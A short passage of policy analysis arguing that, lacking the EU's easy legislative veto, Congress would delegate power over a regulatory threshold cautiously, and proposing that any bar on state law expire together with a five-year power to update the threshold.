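The lack of an easy veto also affects how much power Congress will delegate. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can revoke the power to change the threshold by its own vote. Congress would need a new statute, and usually the president's signature, which gives members a reason to delegate only the power to raise the threshold. They could instead delegate the power to raise or lower it, and have that power expire after five years unless they renewed it. But if they failed to renew it, the threshold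 would freeze and the states would remain barred, so the bar on state law should expire on the same day as the power to update.
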